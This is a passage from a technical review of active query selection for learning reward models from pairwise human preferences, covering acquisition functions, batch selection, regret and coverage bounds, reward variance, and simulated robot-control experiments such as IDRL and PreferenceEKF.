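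This method concentrates comparisons on outputs that could plausibly be the best, without calculating how much an answer would reveal about the reward. If a prompt has ten candidate outputs and one of the same three always scores highest under every plausible reward, the annotator will never see the other seven. This is useful for training a policy to produce good outputs, but it is a drawback if the reward model also needs to rank poor ones. The method also ignores noise in the annotator's answers, so it may choose two outputs so close in quality that the answer is almost random.

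### Choosing several pairs at once

Annotators usually work through queries in batches, and the model updates only after a batch is complete. The highest-scoring pairs are often near-duplicates, so their answers give overlapping information. In the chatbot example, asking two annotators about the same pair is worth 0.52 bits, less than the 0.63 bits obtained by adding the scores, because the second answer adds only 0.205 bits on average after the first.

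BatchBALD corrects for this by calculating the information in all the answers jointly. The number of possible answer combinations doubles with each added query, reaching 1,024 for a batch of ten. A batch of 125 has far too many to list, so the algorithm has to sample them. D-optimal design takes less computation and still accounts for overlap, because a second pair in the same direction increases the determinant less than the first did.

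Other methods add diversity as a separate requirement. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two that began in robotics. One clusters the high-scoring candidates and asks about the pair at the centre of each cluster. The other uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that makes batches with near-duplicates unlikely. More simply, an engineer can add a bonus to a pair's score for its distance from the pairs already in the batch, but then has to decide how to weigh diversity against information.

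There are too many possible batches to score each one, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They give every candidate pair a weight of 1, as if the annotators were going to answer all of them, and calculate how fast the score would change with each weight. They then choose the pairs with the steepest slopes. For D-optimal design, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p)zᵀF⁻¹z, where F now includes the whole pool. Pairs in directions the pool already covers heavily get low scores. Identical pairs still get identical scores, so the shortcut doesn't strictly prevent duplicates.

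Du and colleagues let each candidate's weight vary between 0 and 1, which turns the selection into a smooth optimisation problem. After solving it, they keep the candidates with the largest weights and then look for swaps that improve the score.

### When choosing one query at a time is good enough

Ideally, an algorithm would plan the whole sequence of queries in advance, including which query should follow each possible answer. That problem is NP-hard in general, so most algorithms are greedy. They pick the query that looks best now, use the answer to update the belief about the reward, and repeat.

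Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that greedy choice achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best plan achieves with the same number of queries, if the problem is adaptively submodular and no query is expected to make things worse. Adaptive submodularity is a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a query never grows as other answers come in.

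The condition holds when annotators never make mistakes and the goal is to rule out false hypotheses. Each answer then eliminates every reward inconsistent with it. The answer's entropy given the reward is zero, so expected information gain equals the entropy of the predicted answer. The greedy algorithm therefore chooses the query that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Golovin and Krause proved that, on average, it needs at most (ln(1/p_min) + 1)² times as many queries as the best plan to find the true hypothesis, where p_min is the smallest prior probability. For 1,000 equally likely rewards, that factor is about 63. They cite other proofs in which the factor grows with the logarithm instead of its square.

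The guarantee no longer holds when answers are noisy. Suppose the belief gives a probability of 0.9 that the first output's margin over the second is +2 and 0.1 that it is −2. Asking about the pair has an expected gain of 0.19 bits. If the annotator prefers the second output, the two possibilities become almost equally likely, and asking another annotator about the same pair has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. Adaptive submodularity requires that a query's expected gain never increase as answers arrive, so it fails here. Bıyık and colleagues note that greedy volume removal keeps a guarantee, but only for the volume removed, and a pair of identical outputs removes as much volume as any other.

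Greedy information gain can also do badly when the goal is to identify a group of hypotheses, such as the many rewards that can lead to the same best policy, rather than a single one. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows this for greedily maximising information about the group, and introduces an alternative called EC². EC² links every two hypotheses that belong to different groups and favours queries likely to cut the most links by ruling hypotheses out. If each query has a fixed result for each underlying cause, the expected number of queries EC² needs is guaranteed to be competitive with that of the best plan. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that if the results are random even when the cause is known, some links may survive every query. Bradley–Terry answers are of this kind, since none of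 them rules out any reward completely.

For problems that only partly satisfy the condition, *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) defines a ratio that measures the shortfall and derives guarantees that weaken as the shortfall grows. D-optimal selection within a batch also has a stronger guarantee if the predicted probabilities stay fixed while the algorithm fills the batch. The logarithm of the determinant then has ordinary diminishing returns, so adding the best remaining pair each time achieves at least 63% of the best possible increase.

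Greedy information gain may still perform well on preferences in general without a guarantee, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Which margins are most informative

How much a comparison reveals depends on both how uncertain its answer is and how much the two outputs' features differ. The uncertainty term, p(1 − p), is largest when both answers are equally likely. It is also near its maximum when the outputs have almost the same features, but comparing them reveals very little. A simple case shows how the two effects balance.

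Suppose the reward is r = θx, with a single feature x and a true weight of θ = 1. If two outputs differ by x in that feature, the margin is also x, and the Fisher information about θ is:

x²p(1 − p), where p = σ(x)

The information is zero for an exact tie, rises to 0.20 at a margin of 1, peaks at 0.44 near a margin of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at a margin of 5 and 0.005 at a margin of 10. At the peak, p is about 0.92, so the annotator picks the worse output roughly one time in twelve. The peak is near a margin of 2.4 for any nonzero θ.

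An annotator's occasional mistakes are useful because their frequency indicates how large the margin is. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that an annotator who never makes mistakes reveals only which output is better, so a noisy annotator can be more informative. Liu and colleagues describe a reliability parameter that multiplies the margin, so for an annotator with half the standard reliability, the best margin doubles to 4.8.

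Choosing a margin of 2.4 requires a good guess at θ, the weight the developers are trying to learn. If the true weight is three times the guess, the actual margin is 7.2 and the query provides 9% of the maximum information. If the true weight is a third of the guess, the margin is 0.8 and the query provides 31%. Developers who are unsure of θ are therefore safer choosing pairs that seem a little too close than pairs that seem too far apart.

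With more than one feature, close comparisons regain much of their value. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have an estimated weight of 1, and one output is 3 points more accurate but 3 points less brief than the other. The current best estimate predicts a tie, but other plausible rewards predict clear winners and disagree about which output wins, so the answer can reveal a lot about how users trade accuracy against brevity. It provides about 22 times as much information about the difference between the two weights as a comparison of outputs that differ by 3 points in accuracy alone.

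Shen and colleagues therefore recommend pairs with very different features but only a moderate difference in reward. They compare a pair with a large reward difference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either player is. Some methods instead select pairs with the largest predicted gaps in quality, for reasons that have more to do with training the policy than with estimating the reward.

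The best margin also depends on what the developers want to do with the reward. To rank every pair correctly, they don't need the overall scale of the reward, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. In the one-feature case, only the sign of θ matters. With several features, the trade-offs between them matter, and developers learn these from close calls between dissimilar outputs. Ranking every pair also takes many answers. Establishing the better of two outputs to about two standard errors, using answers about that pair alone, takes around 400 answers at a margin of 0.2 and three at a margin of 2.

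For training a policy, most of those 400 answers would be wasted, since a policy that produces the slightly worse output loses only 0.2 in reward. The reward's scale does matter, because the KL penalty has a fixed strength β. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of the better output by e^(margin/β), so an error in the scale changes how far the policy moves. Du and colleagues' criterion accounts for this by weighting each direction of uncertainty by its effect on the trained policy. If all the outputs the policy might produce for a prompt are equally long, the reward's weight on length doesn't affect the policy's choice, so their method assigns no value to learning it.

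### The query loop and its computing cost

Put together, the procedure for asking first and training afterwards is:

1. Collect prompts, generate several outputs for each with the starting policy, and form the candidate pairs.
2. Draw a set of rewards from the current belief, and score every output under each of them.
3. Calculate the acquisition function for every candidate pair.
4. Select the pair with the highest score, or a batch with little overlap.
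5. Show the selected pairs to annotators and record their answers.
6. Update the belief, and return to step 2.
7. Stop when the label budget runs out or the remaining queries are no longer worth their cost, then train the policy on the average of the plausible rewards.

Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping when every query's expected information gain is less than the cost of its answer. They present this rule as optimal, but it can stop too early because it looks only one query ahead. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, if an answer costs the equivalent of 0.20 bits, the rule stops at once because the expected gain is only 0.19 bits. A plan that asks once, and asks again only after a surprising answer, would gain 0.28 bits at an average cost of 0.24.

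The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts per round, with ten outputs each. They compared only outputs for the same prompt, which left 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in all, and the algorithms scored a random 20,000 candidates. An algorithm can only choose queries from its candidate pool, so a larger pool gives it more good ones to choose from.

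Scoring takes little compute if the language model under the reward model stays frozen, because the engineers can run the 5,000 outputs through it once and store the features. With 100 sampled rewards, information gain then takes 500,000 output scores and about two million subtractions, plus the entropy calculations. D-optimal scoring takes more: with 4,096 features, the covariance matrix has about 17 million entries, and scoring 20,000 pairs takes roughly 340 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can finish in about a second. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over 5,000 outputs of 500 tokens each takes about 50,000 times as much arithmetic as D-optimal scoring, not counting the compute needed to generate the outputs. If training also changes the features, the engineers have to run the outputs through the model again after every update.

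Updating the belief can take longer than choosing the query. Zhou and Biyik restricted the belief to 200 directions in the parameter space of a small network and updated it from the latest answer alone. Their method ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as a sampling method applied to the last layer, mainly because both alternatives retrained on all the earlier answers each time. Retraining a small reward model on stored features is still practical. Shen and colleagues report that it takes a few minutes with 10,000 comparisons, much less time than people need to make them.

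## What theory says about reward uncertainty and policy quality

Whether less uncertainty about the reward leads to a better policy depends on where the remaining errors lie and how policy training responds to them. If every error is small, the best policy under the estimated reward is provably close to the best under the true reward. A small average error does not guarantee this, and most tests of reward models measure average error.

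### A bound from the largest error

Let r be the intended reward and r̂ the estimate. Suppose the estimated margin between any two outputs to a prompt is within e of the true margin. Let a be the output with the highest intended reward and b the output with the highest estimated reward. Then:

1. r̂(a) − r̂(b) ≤ 0, because b has the highest estimate.
2. r(a) − r(b) ≤ r̂(a) − r̂(b) + e, because the estimated margin is off by at most e.
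3. Therefore r(a) − r(b) ≤ e.

The left side of the last line is the regret of a policy that always produces b. If no margin is off by more than 0.2, that policy loses at most 0.2 in intended reward.

The argument also works with the KL penalty, because the penalty is the same under both rewards. In that case, Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter bound of e²/(8β) on the regret for the penalised objective. With e = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.05.

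If the best output's reward exceeds every other output's by more than e, the regret is zero, because choosing any other output would give a regret above the bound. Further queries about that prompt would make the reward estimate more precise without changing which output is best.

The bound is an upper limit, so a larger error doesn't imply a worse policy. For example, an estimate that doubles every reward gets large margins badly wrong but still ranks the best output first. The proof also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest estimated reward, which real training may not do.

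### From comparisons to guarantees

Nobody can check every margin, because the intended reward is unknown. Statisticians instead construct a confidence region, a set of rewards that contains the intended one with high probability. For linear rewards with fixed features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When the comparisons cover every feature direction, it reduces to:

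average squared margin error on the compared pairs ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and γ is a lower bound on p(1 − p). The bound γ is small when some comparisons have obvious winners.

This bound covers only the pairs that annotators compared. For another pair with feature difference z, the squared margin error is at most zᵀΣ⁻¹z times the right-hand side, where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs. The less often annotators compared outputs that differ in a similar way, the larger this factor is.

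Choosing queries can help when random pairs rarely differ in some feature. Suppose 99% of randomly drawn pairs differ only in accuracy and 1% only in brevity. An algorithm that splits the same number of queries evenly between the two gets 50 times as many answers about brevity as random sampling would. Since errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of answers, the error in the brevity weight is about seven times smaller, while the error in the accuracy weight is only 1.4 times larger. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. The benefit is largest for the worst-estimated margin, and it may be small on average if the policy rarely faces a trade-off involving brevity.

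Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, extended this kind of reasoning to the policy. They make the following assumptions:

- The reward is linear in known features of bounded size.
- The probability of each answer depends on the margin through a known curve, whose slope never falls below a known positive constant.
- For every prompt, the best output beats every output that is not equally good by at least a gap Δ, which the algorithm knows.

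Prompts arrive one at a time. For each prompt, the algorithm draws a random output as a baseline and finds the output that could plausibly beat the baseline by the largest margin. If the uncertainty about that margin is below a threshold, the algorithm uses that output without asking an annotator. Otherwise, it draws an output from the current policy, asks an annotator to compare it with the baseline, and updates the policy and the reward estimate.

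The threshold is low enough that the remaining error is smaller than Δ, so an output chosen without a query must be the best one, for the same reason as in the zero-regret case above. Regret therefore builds up only in rounds with a query. The number of these rounds is limited because each query adds information in a direction where the algorithm was uncertain, and there are only d independent directions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret is at most of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ², however many prompts arrive.

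The gap assumption is hard to defend for language. If two near-paraphrases differ in reward by 0.001, Δ is at most 0.001. Even with a gap of 0.1 and 4,096 features, d²/Δ² is about 1.7 billion, while InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 prompts. The theorem describes how the number of queries scales but doesn't predict how many a developer needs. It also gives no lower limit for the random baseline, so it doesn't prove that chosen queries beat random ones. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for tasks with many steps, with a near-optimal trade-off between regret and queries. Its algorithm samples reward models from a distribution to keep query selection computationally tractable.

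Ji and colleagues also built a practical version for language models, called ADPO, which their theorem doesn't cover. It collects a label only when the model's own preference between two outputs is weak, and otherwise trains on the preference the model predicts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. With 32,000 labels, ADPO averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, against 58.66 for ordinary DPO with all the labels. The lead comes entirely from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and on the other five ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0.

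Even that lead may not come from the choice of queries. When Ji and colleagues removed the predicted answers and trained only on the labelled pairs, the average was about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, while ordinary DPO reached 58.6 with about 36,000.

### A guarantee for asking first

The algorithm of Ji and colleagues mixes queries with policy updates. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for a procedure much closer to the proposal to ask first. It applies to tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, where people compare whole trajectories. The procedure has four stages:

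1. The algorithm explores the environment without any feedback until it can predict what would happen under any policy.
2. It repeatedly picks the two policies whose average features differ in the direction that earlier picks cover least, and then runs each chosen pair to produce two trajectories.
3. People compare the trajectories, and a reward is fitted to their answers.
4. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest estimated reward.

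The coverage condition requires the comparisons to span the ways any two policies' average features can differ. Theorists who study fixed datasets usually have to assume some form of coverage. Here the algorithm creates coverage by exploring, so it could avoid the problem Christiano and colleagues had when they asked all their queries first.

For fixed trajectory lengths and fixed limits on the features and weights, about κ²d²/ε² comparisons are enough to find a policy within ε of the best one. This bound does not depend on the number of situations or actions, because the algorithm uses human comparisons only to learn the reward. Zhan and colleagues compare it with the bound for an earlier algorithm that collected feedback throughout training, which also grew with the numbers of situations and actions. Judged by these upper bounds, separating exploration from feedback requires fewer labels.

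An algorithm that chooses every query before receiving the first answer has no information about the reward, so it can't aim for moderate margins. The bound accounts for this through κ², where κ is the value of 1/(p(1 − p)) at the largest possible margin. κ is about 150 when that margin is 5 and 22,000 when it is 10.

Zhan and colleagues reduce this factor by having people compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. If one action can change the total reward by at most 1, κ falls to about 5. However, people then have to judge how well each action would turn out if every later action were optimal, which may be harder than comparing two finished trajectories.

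For language models, the environment is easy to predict because each new token is simply added to the text, but it is hard to produce outputs that cover everything a trained policy might do. An algorithm cannot search all possible policies of a large language model, and its features may not capture the differences that people care about.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a reward model scores every output correctly except one, which it overestimates by 10, and the starting policy produces that output with probability 0.001. The average error over the starting policy's outputs is only 0.01, but a policy that maximises the estimated reward may produce the overestimated output every time.

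The KL penalty limits the damage by an amount that depends on β. Suppose the overestimated output has an intended reward of −2 and a score of +8, while every other output has an intended reward and a score of 0. With β = 1, the best policy under the estimate produces the bad output 75% of the time, and the average intended reward falls to −1.5. With β = 4, the probability is 0.7% and the average is about −0.015. The stronger penalty also limits real improvement, because a correct margin of 2 multiplies the odds of the better output by 1.6 at β = 4, compared with 7.4 at β = 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves more generally that the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty is reduced.

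Unless the average error is zero, it cannot rule this out for every distribution of outputs. An average error of 0.0001 permits an error of 10 on an output with probability 0.00001. If every output has at least probability p_min, however, an average error of m limits any single error to m/p_min and the regret to 2m/p_min. This guarantee is useful for a small set of outputs but useless for long texts, because p_min becomes too small. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole output has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹.

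Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connected average error, coverage and regret for methods that sample outputs from a fixed starting policy and use a reward model to choose among them. They measure coverage by averaging the ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) over the outputs of a good policy π*. The resulting number, C, is large when good outputs are rare under the starting policy. If the good policy always gives one output that the starting policy produces with probability 0.001, C is 1,000. Huang and colleagues proved that for any such method there are cases with regret of at least

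¼ · √(C · average squared error)

With C = 1,000 and a typical error of 0.01, this is 0.08, or eight times the typical error.

One such method, best-of-N sampling, generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. In the example above, the overestimated output is among the candidates 1% of the time when N is 10 and 63% of the time when N is 1,000, and it is returned whenever it appears. A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include a very good output, but also a badly overestimated one. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which regret grows roughly with the square root of N.

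Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem for a policy that maximises a fitted reward. They constructed a case with four possible outputs in which expected regret is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons, n, even though the fitted reward converges when error is measured on the compared pairs. They also analysed a pessimistic method, which subtracts more from a policy's estimated reward when the data cover its outputs poorly. In the same case, its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Developers can therefore use uncertainty estimates to make policy training avoid outputs whose rewards are uncertain, as well as to choose queries.

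Random queries are unlikely to reveal an error on a rare output. If the starting policy produces an output with probability 0.001, that output will appear about once in 500 random comparisons. An algorithm that selects outputs with poorly covered features may find it much sooner, provided the output has unusual features and is in the candidate pool.

Actual training may also never reach the rare output. As the first section explained, Shang and colleagues proved that errors on very improbable outputs barely affect a simplified form of policy training. This guarantee weakens as training continues, because the probability below which errors barely matter shrinks exponentially. A long training run could therefore reach the overestimated output when a short one might not.

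Shang and colleagues also found that the direction of an error matters. An output that scores below the policy's initial average generally doesn't gain probability, so underestimating it further is usually harmless unless it is actually the best output. Overestimates are more dangerous, but an acquisition function that measures only the width of the uncertainty doesn't distinguish them from underestimates.

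### When an accurate reward gives little signal

In the three-line proof, a perfect reward estimate has e = 0, so the best policy under that estimate has no regret. The proof does not cover how long training takes to approach that policy, and Razin and colleagues showed that it can take arbitrarily long.

Their key quantity is reward variance, which is half the average squared margin between two outputs drawn from the policy. Low variance means that the policy's own outputs get nearly equal scores. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

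(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit on training time rises tenfold.

A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still improve the policy arbitrarily slowly. Another model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can provably improve it quickly if it scores one good output much higher than everything else. This part of the theory covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every output.

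The experiments with Pythia-2.8B fit the theory. The perfectly accurate but slow reward model described in the first section had a variance of 0.11, while the learned reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated with the gain in intended reward at 0.83. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28, partly because the comparison included the perfectly accurate model. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

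High reward variance alone is not enough to improve a policy on the intended reward. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models. One reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training with it produced the largest gains in its own score. But its rankings were inaccurate, and the intended reward didn't rise accordingly. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

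These results give some support to reducing uncertainty before training. In a Bayesian belief, the estimated margin is the average over all plausible rewards, so opposing possibilities cancel out. When a margin is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the estimate is zero and the policy has no reason to prefer either output. After one answer, the estimate is 1.5 in favour of the output that the annotator preferred. In general, if the belief is correct on average, then

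average squared estimate = average squared margin − average remaining variance

Answers that reduce uncertainty about how much the reward differs between the policy's own outputs should therefore tend to increase reward variance and strengthen the training signal. But if the intended reward is nearly the same for all of these outputs, no query can widen the differences.

### Uncertainty that does not affect the policy

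Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, p, q and r, with rewards that are equally likely to be (3, 1, 0) or (3, 0, 1). Comparing q with r has an expected information gain of 0.16 bits, while comparing p with either has a gain of only 0.01 bits. An algorithm that maximises information about the reward will therefore select the comparison of q with r, even though p is the best output regardless of the result.

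With a KL penalty, the policy keeps some probability on q and r, so the answer has a small positive value. If β = 1 and the starting policy gives each output equal probability, perfect knowledge of the rewards would improve the penalised objective by 0.018.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, IDRL, that ignores this kind of uncertainty. It draws several rewards from the current belief and trains a candidate policy for each. If G(π) is the average total reward of policy π, the algorithm then makes two choices:

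1. Find the two candidate policies π₁ and π₂ for which the entropy of G(π₁) − G(π₂) is highest.
2. Choose the query whose answer is expected to give the most information about G(π₁) − G(π₂).

In the example with p, q and r, every candidate policy produces p, so there is no difference between them left to learn about. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects food but has time for only a few steps. The two plausible best routes both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs only two queries, about the apple and the corn, instead of four.

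IDRL uses the difference in total reward between policies, not just which policy is better. If two policies are almost equally good, it matters little which one is chosen, even if it is very uncertain which is better. Lindner and colleagues also tested a method that picks the queries expected to change the current policy most. IDRL did better in small grid worlds, since a large change in the policy isn't necessarily an improvement.

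The clearest results come from two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert answered 20 queries, and the researchers then measured the regret of the trained policy.

| Query selection | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
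| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to maximise information about the reward was no better than choosing them at random, while IDRL cut the regret by about 80% or more. IDRL did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward overall. The other methods spread their queries along the whole corridor, whereas IDRL first asked about the area near the start and moved on as the policy improved. These results are direct evidence that chosen queries can produce a better policy from the same number of labels. But the expert in these tests gave numerical ratings of clips, which contain more information than comparisons.

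With comparisons, the results were more mixed. In a simple driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than maximising information about the reward. Lindner and colleagues also tested a neural network version on eight standard robot tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons. It learned faster on average, but it was clearly better on Hopper, a one-legged robot, about the same on Walker2d, and worse than random selection on HalfCheetah. By default, IDRL could also choose from clips of its candidate policies, which the other methods didn't have. Removing these clips usually made it worse, but improved it in one task.

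Training the candidate policies is slow. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours with IDRL and two to three hours with the other methods. On the eight standard tasks, IDRL took about 80 hours per run instead of 20. For a large language model, training several extra policies before the main training run could cost more than the labels it saves. Double Thompson sampling takes less compute because it trains no extra policies. In the example above, it would pick p every time and never query q and r.

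Ignoring q and r is a mistake if the developers need the reward model for anything else. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) use a similar three-output example to argue against judging a reward model by regret. A model that identifies the best output has no regret even if it can't rank the other two, and Zhao and Jun consider such finer distinctions crucial for alignment. Their method aims to rank every pair correctly. It queries pairs whose winner is still in doubt and skips a pair if the confidence interval for its margin excludes zero, however wide the interval is.

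The better approach depends on how long the reward model will be in use. The order of q and r hardly matters if the model will train one policy that can reliably produce p, but it could matter a great deal if the model will later train a weaker policy that rarely produces p. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. IDRL learns what is needed for a good policy in one environment, and the resulting reward model may not generalise well to others.

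## Simulated control tasks where the true reward is known

Video games and simulated robots give the cleanest test of whether chosen queries lead to better policies, because the task's built-in reward can score the final policy exactly. Two training runs can be identical except for the rule that picks the queries, so a consistent difference in score must come from the rule. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, divides the score by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. A result of 1 means that the two policies scored equally well.

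These tasks differ from language-model training in ways that limit what the results can show. A typical reward model for a robot with 17 sensor readings has about 5,400 weights, whereas reward models for language have billions. The policy usually starts untrained, and no penalty keeps it near a competent starting point. The simulated annotators also tend to follow the formula that the reward model assumes, so the update rule is correct by construction. Lee and colleagues tried to relax this last assumption by using six simulated annotators.

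| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps, so a step ten before the end counts 35% as much as the last |

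Only the myopic annotator makes systematic errors. Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, which did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake annotators, even though both chose their queries by ensemble disagreement.

### Mixed results from the first ablation

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose queries by ensemble disagreement and compared the results with training on randomly chosen pairs. Each robot task used 700 simulated labels and five runs, and each Atari game used 5,500 labels and three runs. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement produced a worse policy than choosing at random. They called disagreement a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of their information instead.

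Choosing queries could improve the policies only slightly on the robot tasks, because 700 labels already brought them close to policies trained on the true reward. It could also save little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one training run cost about $25.

*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's dissertation, tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. The first task was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Scores varied so much between runs that Clarke needed 40 repeats to get a usable average in the first experiment. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch helped both random and chosen queries, and information gain worked better when it picked one pair at a time rather than ten. But with both changes,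 none of four acquisition functions was significantly better than random selection.

The uncertainty estimates were of some use. When Clarke added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50, random selection wasted about half its labels on duplicates and did much worse, while information gain did about as well as before. The problem was probably that CartPole is too easy. About 30 labels were enough to solve it, and an ensemble trained on so few labels cannot estimate its uncertainty well.

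Clarke then made a harder task, a four-by-four grid with one goal square and one lava square. About 95% of clips from an untrained agent earned no reward and only about 1% reached the goal, so roughly one random pair in fifty included a success. Selecting queries by information gain or by disagreement took fewer labels than random selection on this task, though Clarke ran only three repeats. Selection cannot help if successes are so rare that none get into the candidate pool. Clarke gives the example of Enduro, a driving game in which an agent exploring at random hardly ever passes another car.

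Chosen queries therefore seem to help most at intermediate difficulty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found a similar pattern when it varied the number of random queries asked before selection began, using recorded random behaviour of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. With 50 initial queries, selection by ensemble disagreement scored 41.6 and random selection scored 34.2. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial queries, which were probably too few to train a useful ensemble, and with 100, which were probably enough to train a good reward model without selection.

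Lee and colleagues found a clearer benefit on Quadruped, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They compared rules for choosing queries over ten runs each, using PEBBLE, an algorithm that has the robot explore varied movements before the first query. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted answer worked better than choosing them at random. A rule that chose queries to cover as wide a variety of clips as possible did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

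The success of entropy is surprising because the rule favours near-ties, but results with the equal annotator suggest part of the explanation. With 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy received more "equal" answers than the other rules but still produced better policies. An "equal" answer is informative because it gives the reward model evidence that the margin is close to zero. People who have to pick a winner cannot give that answer, and they may also find such pairs tiring to judge.

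*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several annotators with different priorities, normally selects clips at random. In its experiments, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large helped only modestly, and the amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered significantly more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame.

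### Sixty queries with a Kalman filter

Most of these experiments alternate between asking queries and training the policy. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, is closer to the proposal to ask first. It selects queries from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and finishes learning the reward before training a policy.

The method uses an extended Kalman filter to estimate the reward and track the uncertainty in that estimate. A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, such as a vehicle's position from radar readings. Here, the hidden quantity is the set of reward model weights, and each answer to a preference query is a measurement. The Bradley–Terry curve isn't a straight line, so the extended version of the filter approximates it with its tangent at the current estimate.

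A full covariance matrix for 5,400 weights would have about 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik reduce this to 40,000 by allowing the weights to vary in only 200 directions. They find these directions by training the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, saving 200 snapshots of its weights along the way, and extracting the main directions in which the weights moved. Each possible reward model then corresponds to a list of 200 coordinates.

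Each update, simplified, has four steps. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the coordinates, and let g measure how fast the reward margin changes with each coordinate.

1. Predict the probability p that the first clip wins.
2. Calculate h = p(1 − p)g, which measures how fast that probability changes with each coordinate.
3. Calculate the gain, k = Σh / (hᵀΣh + V), where V is the assumed variance of the noise in an answer.
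4. Add k × (answer − p) to the estimated coordinates, and subtract khᵀΣ from the covariance matrix.

A surprising answer changes the estimate more than an expected one. Zhou and Biyik also add a little uncertainty back before each update, which keeps the filter from fitting the early answers too closely.

Zhou and Biyik set V to 0.07 for every query, but under the Bradley–Terry model the answer to an evenly matched pair has a variance of 0.25. The filter therefore treats answers about closely matched pairs as more reliable than they are. In the earlier example of a single weight with a prior variance of 1 and a feature difference of 2, one answer should reduce the variance to 0.63, but the four steps above reduce it to 0.22. Zhou and Biyik report that results were sensitive to the noise settings. With their chosen values, the filter still had the lowest calibration error of the five methods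 they compared.

The test covered 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots and mazes. The tasks included running robots, a hand twirling a pen, and a ball moving through a maze. After the eight initial comparisons, each method could select 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model and picked the worse clip about 5–15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik ran each method 12 times on each task and measured how well the reward model predicted 3,000 held-out answers.

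The table shows how much each method improved when it chose queries by information gain instead of at random. The improvement is the difference in normalised area under the learning curve, so both faster learning and better final performance increase it.

| How the method represents its belief | Gain over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
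| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | <0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | <0.001 |

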